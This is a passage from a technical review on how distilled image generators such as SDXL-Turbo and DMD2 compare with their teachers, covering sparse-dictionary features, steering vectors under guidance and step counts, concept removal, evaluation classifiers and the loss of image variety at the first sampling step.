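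Training a crosscoder on SDXL and Turbo would require running both on the same latents at the same resolution, with the compromises described earlier. A feature with a short vector in one model would also need testing in that model, because it could be weak or rare rather than absent.

### How closely two dictionaries for one model agree

A researcher could instead train a separate dictionary on each model and count how many features match. This gives neither model's features priority, but the count is hard to interpret unless we know how well two dictionaries trained on the same model would match.

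The evidence is mixed on whether separate training runs lead to the same features. Surkov and colleagues cite early work on language models in which they largely did. Xu and colleagues cite a later paper, Paulo and Belrose's "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (2025). The 150 dictionaries that Xu and colleagues trained can't settle the question for image models, because they used only one random seed per configuration.

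Two dictionaries can differ because there is often more than one good way to divide up the same activations. For pictures of red and blue dresses, one dictionary might learn "red", "blue" and "dress", and use two features per picture. Another might learn "red dress" and "blue dress", and use only one. Both could reconstruct every activation perfectly, even though no feature in the first has an exact match in the second.

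Agreement between two Turbo dictionaries that differ only in random seed would set a realistic ceiling for agreement between a Turbo dictionary and an SDXL dictionary. Suppose we count two features as a match when their vectors have a cosine above 0.8, and 50 percent of features match between the two Turbo dictionaries. If 45 percent match between a Turbo dictionary and an SDXL dictionary, distillation has made little difference to the count. Without the ceiling, 45 percent would look as if Turbo had lost more than half of SDXL's features.

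Using one dictionary on both models avoids this problem, because feature 4977 has the same encoder and vector for both. But the choice of dictionary still affects the conclusion. A "red dress" feature might be equally active in both models while a "red" feature is not. Repeating the comparison with several dictionaries trained from different seeds would show which differences between teacher and student depend on how one dictionary divides the activations.

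## Steering with the same direction under different guidance and step counts

Even if a dictionary feature is active on the same content in SDXL and Turbo, adding its vector can visibly change Turbo's image and seem to do nothing to SDXL's. SDXL may still have the feature, because its two passes per step and its many steps can change the vector's effect on the final image.

### Why a working direction can look inert

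The guidance formula from the first section can be rearranged as

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_{\text{prompted}} + (1-w)\,\epsilon_{\text{unprompted}}$$

With $w=5$, the guided noise prediction is five times the prompted prediction minus four times the unprompted one. Suppose adding a steering vector inside the network shifts the noise prediction by $\delta$ in either pass. The net shift in the guided prediction depends on which passes receive the vector.

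| Where the vector goes | Net shift | With $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Added to both passes | $w\delta+(1-w)\delta=\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Added to the prompted pass only | $w\delta$ | $5\delta$ |
| Added to the prompted pass, subtracted from the unprompted one | $w\delta-(1-w)\delta=(2w-1)\delta$ | $9\delta$ |

Turbo has a single unguided pass, so its shift is also $\delta$. In SDXL, however, guidance multiplies the prompt's effect by five but does not amplify a vector added to both passes. The vector's effect is therefore much smaller relative to the prompt's in SDXL than in Turbo.

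Surkov and colleagues tried all three options on SDXL with feature 4977 from one of their Turbo dictionaries, a feature that produces tiger texture. Adding it to both passes produced no tiger texture, even at twice the strength they used for the other two options. Adding it to the prompted pass alone worked, and adding it to the prompted pass while subtracting it from the unprompted pass worked best. If $w$ was 5, the predicted shifts are $2\delta$ (at the doubled strength), $5\delta$ and $9\delta$, which matches the order of the observed effects, though the evidence is only a set of pictures for one feature.

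The calculation is a linear approximation, and it doesn't explain why the texture vanished completely, because a shift of $2\delta$ should still have some effect. One possible reason is that the two passes respond differently to the vector. If the vector shifts the prompted pass by $\delta_p$ and the unprompted pass by $\delta_u$, the net shift is $5\delta_p-4\delta_u$. If the unprompted pass responded 25 percent more strongly, the net shift would be zero at any vector strength. Recording both predictions with and without the vector would show whether this happens.

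Better measurements exist for a different model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied versions of this model that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning. They trained separate steering vectors for the prompted and unprompted passes, which together reproduce most of the improvement when added to the original model. At their guidance scale of 4.5, the prompted prediction has a weight of 4.5 and the unprompted one a weight of −3.5. Using all the vectors raised the average PickScore, which predicts which images people prefer, by 1.42 points. The prompted-pass vectors alone raised it by 1.50, and the unprompted-pass vectors alone lowered it by 1.34. We would expect these opposite effects, because the two sets of vectors point in similar directions but the weights have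 opposite signs.

Adding the same vector to both passes can still work if training takes guidance into account. Meral and colleagues saw a gain of 1.30 points when they trained shared vectors for the two passes, compared with 1.46 when they trained separate ones. Surkov and colleagues' tiger vector came from a model without guidance, so its training didn't account for two passes.

LoRAs may avoid much of this problem, because what they add depends on the activations they receive, which differ between the passes. This could be one reason the sliders Gandikota and Bau tested worked both on SDXL with guidance and on Turbo without it.

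A comparison of steering in a teacher and a student should therefore match the net shift rather than the strength setting. With $w=5$, a strength of 1 in Turbo corresponds to a strength of 0.2 applied only to SDXL's prompted pass, if the two networks respond equally. At equal strength settings, SDXL could seem five times as sensitive as Turbo because of guidance alone.

### One addition or twenty-five

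Adding a vector at 25 steps doesn't push the image 25 times as far as adding it once. Let $\sigma_t=\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$, the ratio of noise to image at timestep $t$. A sampler that adds no new noise moves from $t$ to a lower timestep $t'$ by

$$\frac{z_{t'}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{t'}}}=\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}-(\sigma_t-\sigma_{t'})\,\tilde\epsilon$$

If the vector shifts every prediction by $\delta$, the final latent moves by $-\delta$ times the sum of the drops in $\sigma$ across all steps. That sum is the total drop from start to finish, so it is the same for a one-step student as for a sampler that takes many steps.

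This leaves out two things that can make the models differ. The vector may shift the prediction by different amounts at different noise levels, and the teacher's later steps respond to the altered latent. Those steps might sharpen a faint stripe into a clear one or remove it as an error.

The drops in $\sigma$ are also much larger in the early steps. For SDXL's noise schedule with 25 evenly spaced timesteps, the first five steps account for about 65 percent of the total drop and the last five for about 4 percent. An early intervention should therefore change the latent more than a late one, even if the network is equally sensitive throughout.

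Surkov and colleagues compared such windows on SDXL, adding features during steps 0–5, 5–10 and so on, or from a chosen step to the end. They applied the tiger texture, for example, to a pirate's face and to all of a cat except its ears. Adding a feature throughout changed the picture a great deal, while starting later preserved more of the original. Features from up.0.1, the "style" block, began to work later than features from down.2.1, the "composition" block. The uneven drops can't explain this difference, because they apply equally to both blocks. The difference does fit the usual order of generation, in which layout forms before texture. The evidence is again pictures rather than scores.

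Turbo can't follow that schedule when it runs for one step. Surkov and colleagues suggest that it instead goes from composition to style across the blocks of a single pass. Adding the vector only once in each model to make the comparison fair can therefore mislead. A style vector added only at SDXL's first step might do little, even though the same vector works in Turbo's only step and would work at a later step in SDXL.

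Meral and colleagues found that their vectors for the first half of the 40 steps raised PickScore by 1.16 points when used alone, while those for the second half raised it by 0.24. Using separate vectors for the two halves together gained 1.47 points, barely more than the 1.46 gained by using one set for all the steps. This is surprising, because the average change that reinforcement learning made to the activations pointed in almost unrelated directions in the first five and last five steps, with a cosine similarity of 0.09.

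The vectors also worked at different sampler settings. Meral and colleagues trained them with 40 sampling steps and a guidance scale of 4.5, then tried 20 and 28 steps and guidance scales of 3, 6 and 7. The vectors kept 90 to 96 percent of the reinforcement-learned model's improvement in PickScore at the same settings. For vectors that help the model write legible text in images, the range was 85 to 101 percent. Moderate changes in step count and guidance therefore don't necessarily make a direction ineffective. Going from SDXL to Turbo is a much larger change, and it also changes the weights.

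### FLUX features from one step to twenty-five

FLUX.1-dev imitates guidance in a single pass, so researchers can vary the step count without the complication of two passes. Surkov and colleagues trained a dictionary on layer 18 of one-step FLUX.1-schnell and injected its features into four-step schnell and 25-step dev. Their pictures show that the features affect both models' images at several strengths.

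However, they give no success rates or measurements of side effects. They also added each vector to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, because this gave high-quality results. This is a stronger intervention than adding it once, and it makes the result harder to interpret, because a vector that fades after layer 18 in dev could still change the picture by being added again at each later layer. The pictures are also only indirect evidence about distillation, since dev may be schnell's sibling rather than its teacher.

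### Using a student's vectors to remove concepts from its teacher

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025), which removes unwanted content from images, reports the most extensive measurements of moving a steering vector between a student and its teacher. It computes a vector for each cross-attention layer from 50 pairs of prompts, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). It runs one-step Turbo on the pairs, averages each layer's output over positions and prompts, and subtracts the average for the prompts without the unwanted content from the average for those with it. It then uses these vectors at all 30 steps of SDXL.

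Their edit differs from adding a constant. If $c$ is a cross-attention output and $s$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the new output is

$$c' = c-\beta\,(s\cdot c)\,s$$

The dot product $s\cdot c$ measures how much of the concept is present. For example, with $s=(1,0)$ and $c=(3,4)$, setting $\beta=1$ removes the concept and gives $(0,4)$. Gaintseva and colleagues use $\beta=2$, which reverses the concept and gives $(-3,4)$, so the output has the same length as $c$, which is 5. In the version below, they skip positions where the dot product is negative.

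They did the same with SANA-Sprint and its many-step teacher, which they ran for 20 steps. The table shows each teacher before and after the edit. The first two rows use 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and the last row uses ordinary captions.

| Measure | SDXL | SDXL, edited | SANA teacher | SANA teacher, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts found by a nudity detector | 282 | 26 | 91 | 2 |
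| Images flagged as inappropriate | 42.0% | 26.6% | 46.1% | 30.5% |
| CLIP score for Snoopy, removing Snoopy | 74.3 | 48.6 | 79.7 | 48.2 |
| CLIP score for Mickey Mouse, removing Snoopy | 73.1 | 68.2 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| FID, removing nudity (lower is better) | 13.29 | 13.37 | 22.65 | 23.51 |

The students' vectors work on the teachers, and overall image quality barely changes. The effect is much stronger for a specific concept than for the mixture of hate, violence, self-harm and other categories in the second row. Removing Van Gogh's style from SDXL left no images that GPT-4o recognised as Van Gogh's, but it also lowered recognition of four other artists' styles from 95 to about 85 percent. The nudity totals should be read with some care because 178 of the 282 detections in unedited SDXL were feet, bellies or armpits.

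This is a stricter test than adding a vector, because the edit also uses the vector to detect Snoopy. If Turbo's Snoopy vector had a dot product near zero with SDXL's activations for Snoopy, the edit would do nothing. In an example Gaintseva and colleagues show from one layer at SDXL's first step, the dot product is high where Snoopy will appear and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog.

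The edit also avoids the problem with guidance. Suppose the dot product is 10 in the prompted pass, because the prompt mentions Snoopy, and 1 in the unprompted pass. With $\beta=2$, the edit shifts the two activations along $s$ by −20 and −2. If the predictions shift in proportion, guidance with $w=5$ combines these into a shift of $5\times(-20)-4\times(-2)=-92$. Subtracting a constant 20 in both passes would give a combined shift of only −20.

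The type of edit made a large difference in a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that used the model's own vectors. At the higher of two strengths, subtracting a constant lowered the Snoopy score from 78.5 to 72.7, while the projection lowered it to 45.8. At the same strength, subtracting a constant nudity vector raised FID on ordinary captions from 14.0 to 55.3, compared with 13.3 for the projection. Gaintseva and colleagues attribute the difference to the projection's ability to adjust to each position. Guidance may also have contributed, if they subtracted the constant in both passes. Since a vector can seem useless even in the model it came from, failure with a constant addition is weak evidence that a student and its teacher represent a concept differently.

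Cross-attention is probably one of the easiest places for this kind of transfer, because SDXL and Turbo share the text encoders that its values come from. The Snoopy vector should keep its direction as long as the few matrices that process the text haven't changed much. A vector from activations that depend more on the image would be a harder test.

The experiments also did not test vectors computed on the teachers themselves. SDXL's own vectors might remove more than the 91 percent of detections that Turbo's removed, or they might do no better. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) includes this control for language models, using vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. It divides the gain from a related model's vectors by the gain from the recipient's own. For a transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, the ratio was 0.28. Those models differ by instruction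 tuning rather than distillation, but the result shows that a transferred vector can help and still be much less effective than the recipient's own.

A fair control would also need to find the native vectors in more than one way. Meral and colleagues found that averaging the difference in activations recovered 22 percent of the improvement in text rendering, while vectors trained to match the improved model's predictions recovered 94 percent. If SDXL's averaged vectors did no better than Turbo's, both sets might still perform well below what a constant vector can achieve.

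No comparable numbers seem to exist for moving a steering vector from SDXL to Turbo or LCM. Editing the prompt's encoding would avoid the need to move a vector between denoisers. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, train a dictionary on the text encoder's activations and use it to add or remove concepts before the denoiser runs. They point out that one dictionary can serve any generator with the same encoder, and they apply the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-dev. SDXL and Turbo would receive the same edited encoding, so success on both would show that they still respond to text in similar ways, but not whether directions inside the denoiser still have the same effect after distillation.

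### When the classifier fails instead of the vector

A transfer can also appear to fail because the classifier used to measure it doesn't work on the second model's images. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, encountered this problem while testing ways to insert and remove objects in Turbo. The benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, includes classifiers for 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles, which its developers had trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Baker tried these classifiers on 100 Turbo images, then trained new ones on Turbo images using the same method.

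| Accuracy on 100 Turbo images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 6% | 96% |
| Object | 91% | 99% |

The original style classifier was barely better than guessing, which would be right 2 percent of the time. Suppose a style vector works on 90 of 100 images in both a teacher and a student, but the classifier recognises 96 percent of the successes in the teacher and 6 percent in the student. It would count about 86 successes in the teacher and 5 in the student, so functional recovery would appear to be 0.06 instead of 1. For removal, the classifier would instead overstate the vector's effect. It would miss the style in 94 percent of the student's unedited images, so even a vector that did nothing would seem to work very well.

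Stable Diffusion 1.5 isn't Turbo's teacher, and the gap between SDXL's images and Turbo's may be smaller. This problem also affects the removal results for SDXL and SANA less, because they compare each teacher with its own unedited images. But any study that compares a teacher's scores with a student's should first test its classifier on unedited images from both.

The retrained classifier's 96 percent accuracy shows that Turbo's 50 styles are easy to tell apart, but not that its "Surrealism" images look like surrealism. If Turbo draws a style in an unusual way, a classifier trained on Turbo's images will learn to label that version as the style. Human raters or a classifier trained on real paintings could check whether Turbo's images match the styles they are meant to show.

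Some failures are real rather than measurement errors. Baker also retrained CASL, a steering method designed for 50-step Stable Diffusion 1.5, on one-step Turbo and scored it with the new classifiers. The score averages the share of target images from which the object disappears and the share of other images whose object survives. CASL scored 0.50 after Baker tuned its strength by search, the same as leaving every image unchanged. SAeUron, another method first tuned for Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored 0.96 after Baker searched again for the right features and strength. Both methods used the same Turbo dictionaries, so a lack of usable features for these objects doesn't explain CASL's failure.

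## The student's first step and the loss of variety

Steering tests measure how a model's output changes when a feature is adjusted from outside. Distillation can preserve that response while changing how often the feature is high without steering. Suppose the later layers of a network depend on one number $s$ and draw a dog facing left when $s=-1$ and right when $s=1$. The teacher's earlier layers compute $s$ from the starting noise and give each value for half of all noises. The student has the same later layers, but its earlier layers give $s=1$ for 95% of noises. Subtracting 2 from $s$ makes a right-facing dog face left in both models, so a steering test finds no difference between them.

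When Gandikota and Bau ran one prompt with many starting noises, students distilled from SDXL produced images that were more alike than SDXL's, even though SDXL's sliders and SliderSpace directions still worked on the students. They traced the loss of variety to the first step of generation.

### When each model fixes the layout

To see how an image develops, Gandikota and Bau took the clean latent implied by the noise prediction at each step, $\hat x_0=(z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and decoded it into an image. (This is the $\hat z_0$ of the first section, and they write $\bar\alpha_t$ for $\alpha_t$.) They used prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and compared each decoded image with the final one using DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. The students had most of their final layout after one step, while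 SDXL needed about 30 percent of its steps to get equally close to its final image.

A four-step student completes 25 percent of its run in its first step, which is close to the 30 percent mark of a 50-step SDXL run. The noise levels differ much more. With evenly spaced steps, SDXL is near timestep 700 at that mark, whereas the student makes its first estimate from pure noise at timestep 999.

Some of this difference arises because SDXL's estimate from pure noise is a blur, which DreamSim will probably score as far from the final image even if the layout is already settled. The comparison therefore shows when a recognisable layout appears, but not whether the first step causes the loss of variety, which Gandikota and Bau had to change the step to establish.

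### Replacing the first step

They ran SDXL for the first step and the student for the rest. To measure variety, they made 100 images per prompt from different noise samples and averaged the DreamSim distance over all pairs of images, so a higher number means more variety. They also tested two other teacher-student pairs, one with a transformer (PixArt) and one with a U-Net (Stable Diffusion 2.1).

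| Teacher and student | Prompts | Teacher | Student | Teacher for the first step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL and DMD2 | Average of five | 0.337 | 0.264 | 0.350 |
| PixArt-Alpha and PixArt-Delta | "image of a car" | 0.342 | 0.198 | 0.339 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-Turbo | "image of a car" | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.294 |

DMD2 had 22 percent less variety than SDXL, and the other two students had over 40 percent less than their teachers. Replacing each student's first step with its teacher's restored nearly all of the lost variety. With SDXL's first step, DMD2 had more variety than SDXL on three of the five prompts ("cute puppy", "futuristic city" and "Van Gogh art").

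As a control, Gandikota and Bau kept DMD2's first step and let SDXL run the later ones. Variety was 0.251, no better than with DMD2 alone. This is the right control, but the table lists only one prompt, "image of a car", which is not among the five in the main test, and still gives values for DMD2 (0.264) and for the replaced first step (0.350) that are identical to the five-prompt averages. If those values were copied from the main test, we don't know DMD2's own score for cars. Its scores on the five prompts range from 0.198 to 0.347, so 0.251 could be an increase or a decrease. The control's sample images of cars do look as repetitive as DMD2's.

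The replacement may increase variety mainly because SDXL leaves the layout undecided. SDXL's first estimate is blurry and has little layout in it. DMD2's sampler then adds noise to reach timestep 749, where the clean latent has a weight of about 0.24 and the noise about 0.97. The student's second step therefore receives mostly noise and may choose the layout itself.

Their result from skipping the first step altogether, without using SDXL, also fits this reading. FID improved from 15.5 to 10.1, slightly better than the 10.8 from using SDXL's first step, though the images matched their prompts less well. But FID compares images across many prompts, so it doesn't measure variety among images from the same prompt. Measuring DreamSim distances for the shortened run would show whether the student can produce that variety without SDXL.

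### Why errors matter most at high noise

Gandikota and Bau also give a mathematical argument for the importance of the first step. If the noise prediction changes by $\Delta\epsilon$, the formula for $\hat x_0$ gives

$$\Delta\hat x_0=-A_t\,\Delta\epsilon,\qquad A_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}$$

The amplification factor $A_t$ is the same ratio of noise to image, $\sigma_t$, used in the calculation of steering over many steps. It is about 14 at $\alpha_t=0.005$ (close to SDXL's highest timestep), 1 at $\alpha_t=0.5$ and 0.1 at $\alpha_t=0.99$. A given change in the noise prediction therefore moves the estimated image about 140 times as far at the start of generation as near the end.

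The second part of the argument is that if a teacher's outputs for the same input vary randomly, a student minimises squared error by outputting their average. For example, if half the teacher's outputs are 1 and half are −1, the student outputs 0, losing a variance of 1. In the estimated image, the lost variance is at least $A_t^2$ times the variance of the teacher's noise predictions. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the first step dominates this loss of variance, because $A_t$ is largest there.

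But the loss also depends on the variance that $A_t^2$ multiplies, which can be very small at high noise. Suppose the teacher's answers are random draws from all the clean latents that could lie behind the noisy one, and clean latents follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The noise predictions then have a variance of $\alpha_t$, and the lost variance is

$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\times\alpha_t=1-\alpha_t$$

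This equals 0.995 at $\alpha_t=0.005$ and 0.5 at $\alpha_t=0.5$. The first step still loses the most, but only about twice as much as a step at $\alpha_t=0.5$, whereas $A_t^2$ alone would give a factor of 199.

The assumptions also fit the students poorly. Gandikota and Bau apply the theorem to Turbo, whose teacher does produce random outputs. However, that teacher only corrects a picture the student has already made, so its outputs vary around the student's layout, and Turbo is also trained with a discriminator. For DMD, they concede that the teacher is deterministic. The variance in the formula is then zero, so the theorem predicts no particular loss of variety. They suggest that DMD's students instead trained on too few of the teacher's images, about 100,000. This can't explain the four-step DMD2 student, which doesn't train on pairs of noises and teacher images.

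The proof also gets the noise schedule backwards by having $\bar\alpha_t$ rise with $t$ from about 0 at $t=0$. By the paper's own definition, $\bar\alpha_t$ is a product of numbers below 1, so it falls as $t$ rises, from nearly 1 for a clean latent towards 0 at the highest noise. The amplification factor is therefore largest at high noise, as Gandikota and Bau conclude, and this error doesn't affect their experiments. The factor explains why a mistake in the first step has large consequences, but it doesn't explain why DMD2 makes one.

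### Blaming the loss or blaming guidance

Many researchers blame the loss that DMD2 uses to match the teacher's distribution, which follows the gradient of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{student}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}\right]$$

Suppose the teacher draws left-facing and right-facing dogs equally often. A student that draws only right-facing dogs has a divergence of $\log(1/0.5)=0.69$, while one that draws even a few pictures the teacher never would has an infinite divergence. The loss therefore penalizes implausible images much more than missing ones. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) adds that the divergence is averaged only over images the student already produces, so nothing in the loss pushes the student to resume producing a kind of image it has dropped.

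This loss allows a collapse but doesn't force one, since it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. Changing the loss seems to help. In *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025), sample images from a student of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were more varied with a Jensen–Shannon loss, which also penalises missing images. But the reverse divergence can't be the only cause, because *One-Way Ticket* (2025) reports limited variety in both LCM and SD-Turbo, which were trained in other ways.

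Classifier-free guidance reduces variety, so it may also contribute to the student's loss. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) notes that a student that learns from a guided teacher inherits any distortion the guidance introduces. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *1.x-Distill*, argue that variety is lost when the teacher uses strong guidance at high noise levels, where the student learns layout. They trained DMD students of two Stable Diffusion 3 models with the teacher's guidance switched off at those levels, and report much more variety with no loss of quality. Lowering guidance at every level instead made the details worse.

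Zhou, Gu and Wang (2025), in *Few-Step Diffusion via Score identity Distillation*, provide some evidence that guidance matters even with a different loss. They distilled SDXL by minimising the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's scores, and still faced a trade-off between variety and a close match to the prompt. Switching off the teacher's guidance and removing the prompt from the second diffusion model improved variety without hurting the match, provided they also trained on real images. But their loss is also averaged over the student's own images, so it shares one weakness of the reverse divergence.

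Guidance also makes the first-step replacement harder to interpret. Gandikota and Bau got the most variety when SDXL ran the first step with almost no guidance, while DMD2 has a guidance scale of 8 built into its weights. The replacement therefore removed both distillation and strong guidance from that step, which may be why the combination produced more varied images than SDXL alone. Repeating the replacement with SDXL's guidance scale at 8 would separate the two effects.

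### Repairing the first step

Later work has tested ways to preserve variety on more prompts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, trained the student's first step to reach the latent that the teacher reaches after five steps from the same noise. They applied the usual DMD loss only to the remaining steps. When they let it affect the first step as well, variety fell again, which supports the view that the DMD loss reduces variety at that step.

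Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to training losses that match the teacher's output one input at a time, in *Restoring Initial Noise Sensitivity in Text-to-Image Distillation via Geometric Alignment*. They give both models a noise sample and a slightly altered copy, and train the student's output to change as the teacher's does. In their measurements, a student of PixArt-Alpha responded to noise 98 percent as strongly as its teacher, although they describe students as responding too weakly. The direction of its response was almost unrelated to the teacher's, with a cosine of 0.012, and their method raised this only to 0.014. The one-step students that Ma and colleagues tested responded more strongly than their teacher at high noise. Students may therefore lose variety because their images change in the wrong ways, rather than too little.

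Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, made the most careful test of the first step. They worked with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-Medium), a diffusion transformer, and a four-step DMD student. They replaced the student's first step with seven teacher steps, then let the student finish the image. Variety rose for 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing more of the student's steps added little, since the first accounted for 91 percent of the possible gain.

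They then repaired the student without running the teacher during generation. They froze the student's weights and trained one vector for each transformer block, which they add to the block's output during the first step only. The vectors are the same for every prompt and noise sample, so they work like steering vectors. For SD3-Medium, they contain 72,192 numbers in total, equal to 0.004 percent of the student's parameter count.

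The table compares these repairs. Variety is one minus the average cosine similarity between DINOv3 features of images made from the same prompt. Wu and colleagues used different prompts from Tang and colleagues, so the numbers can be compared only within a row or between the SD3-Medium rows.

| Repair | Teacher model | Teacher | Student | Repaired student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step trained on the teacher's path | SDXL | 0.219 | 0.109 | 0.173 |
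| The same method, run by Tang and colleagues | SD3-Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.282 |
| Matched response to noise, run by Tang and colleagues | SD3-Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.232 |
| Teacher replaces the first step | SD3-Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.312 |
| Constant vectors in the first step | SD3-Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.294 |
| Constant vectors in the first step | FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 0.234 |

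The repairs that target the first step work best, so the evidence for its importance goes beyond five prompts and the faulty control table. But on SDXL, Wu and colleagues restored only 58 percent of the lost variety by training that step, while Gandikota and Bau restored all of it by replacing the step. Guidance may explain part of the gap, because Wu and colleagues used a scale of 8 for the teacher.

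Tang and colleagues measured how guidance affects their repair. Variety reached 0.313 when they trained the vectors on an unguided teacher and 0.287 when they used a guidance scale of 10. Even the strongly guided version was far above the original student's 0.214, which suggests that guidance isn't the main cause of the lost variety. However, their teacher uses no guidance at the highest noise levels, which include four of the seven steps that define the target. The test therefore provides little evidence about guidance where Li and colleagues think it does the most harm. Tang and colleagues also haven't tested a U-Net, so we don't know whether their vectors would work on SDXL's students.

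Increasing variety usually made some other scores worse. On SD3-Medium, the constant vectors lowered the CLIP score from 0.344 to 0.340 and also lowered two scores that predict human preference, although FID improved. A measure of variety can't distinguish a new composition from a new defect, so it needs to be paired with a measure of quality.

### Switching variety back on

The constant vectors are good evidence that a student can keep an ability it rarely uses. They carry no information about the particular noise, so the differences between the repaired images must come from the frozen student's response to that noise. The size of the vectors doesn't explain the result. Random vectors left variety at 0.219, and reversing the trained ones lowered it to 0.182.

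In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues tried to restore variety to the images SDXL-DMD2 generates. Their method generates thousands of images, finds the main directions in which the images' CLIP features vary, and trains a LoRA for each direction to move images along it. To restore variety in general, they found 64 such directions in DMD2's images for 8,000 captions expanded by a language model. They then switched on a few directions at random for each new image. FID on 30,000 captions improved from 15.5 to 12.1, close to SDXL's 11.7, and the images matched their prompts slightly better.

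SliderSpace also tested variety within a prompt, using 32 directions found for each subject and applying three at a time. DreamSim distances increased for subjects such as monsters, mountains and dogs. People who compared sets of images judged the SliderSpace set more diverse than DMD2's in 72 percent of comparisons and than SDXL's in 65 percent.

These directions came from the student's own images, so the experiment doesn't show that DMD2 kept SDXL's directions. Transferring SliderSpace directions from SDXL tests that, but only for three directions and one prompt. Choosing sliders at random also adds variation from outside the model, replacing variation that the starting noise no longer produces. A control that switched on random LoRAs of the same size would test whether the FID improvement depends on the particular directions.

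Other methods do not change the weights. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) optimises a set of starting noises so that their images differ, which increases variety in SDXL-Turbo and SANA-Sprint. With the right noises, SDXL-Turbo can evidently produce more varied images than it usually does with random ones. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) intervenes on the features of FLUX.2-klein, a four-step model, and also reports more variety with little change in quality.

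None of these experiments measures how often the teacher and student each use the same feature without intervention. Gandikota and Bau write that students rarely activate the directions they retain, but they infer this from the similarity of the images. SliderSpace could be used to test this directly, because each slider has a matching axis in CLIP's feature space. A researcher could generate images of cars with SDXL and DMD2 from the same noises and compare how much each model's images vary along each axis. If DMD2's images vary half as much as SDXL's along the lighting axis but just as much along the colour axis, the loss is specific to certain features. An equal reduction along every axis would suggest a general loss of response to the noise.

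### What to test again on the student

A claim about when a feature acts in the teacher has to be tested again on the student, even if the feature's direction still works there. Suppose an artist adds a texture vector to SDXL only after 30 percent of the steps, so that the layout stays the same. In a four-step student, the corresponding point is probably after the first step, and an edit to the composition would have to begin in the first step. The artist can find the right schedule by adding the vector at each of the student's steps separately and measuring the change in both layout and texture.

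The timing also affects how to interpret a detector's output. For the prompt "Image of dog and cat sitting on sofa", Gandikota and Bau found a cat's face in one of SDXL's early estimates, but the final picture contained only a dog. A detector run at that step would have counted a cat that never appeared. A student that fixes its layout in one step has fewer chances to drop the cat later, so an early detection could predict the student's final image better than it predicts SDXL's.

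Testing a claim about frequency requires images that the student generates without intervention, and detecting a small difference requires many of them. A researcher needs nearly 400 independent images from each model for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 40 percent from one of 50 percent.

The researcher should also count separately for each prompt, because an average over many prompts would hide the kind of loss that DMD2 shows. Suppose the teacher produces a smile half the time for each of ten prompts, while the student always produces one for five of them and never for the other five. Both models produce smiles 50 percent of the time overall, but the student no longer varies within any prompt.
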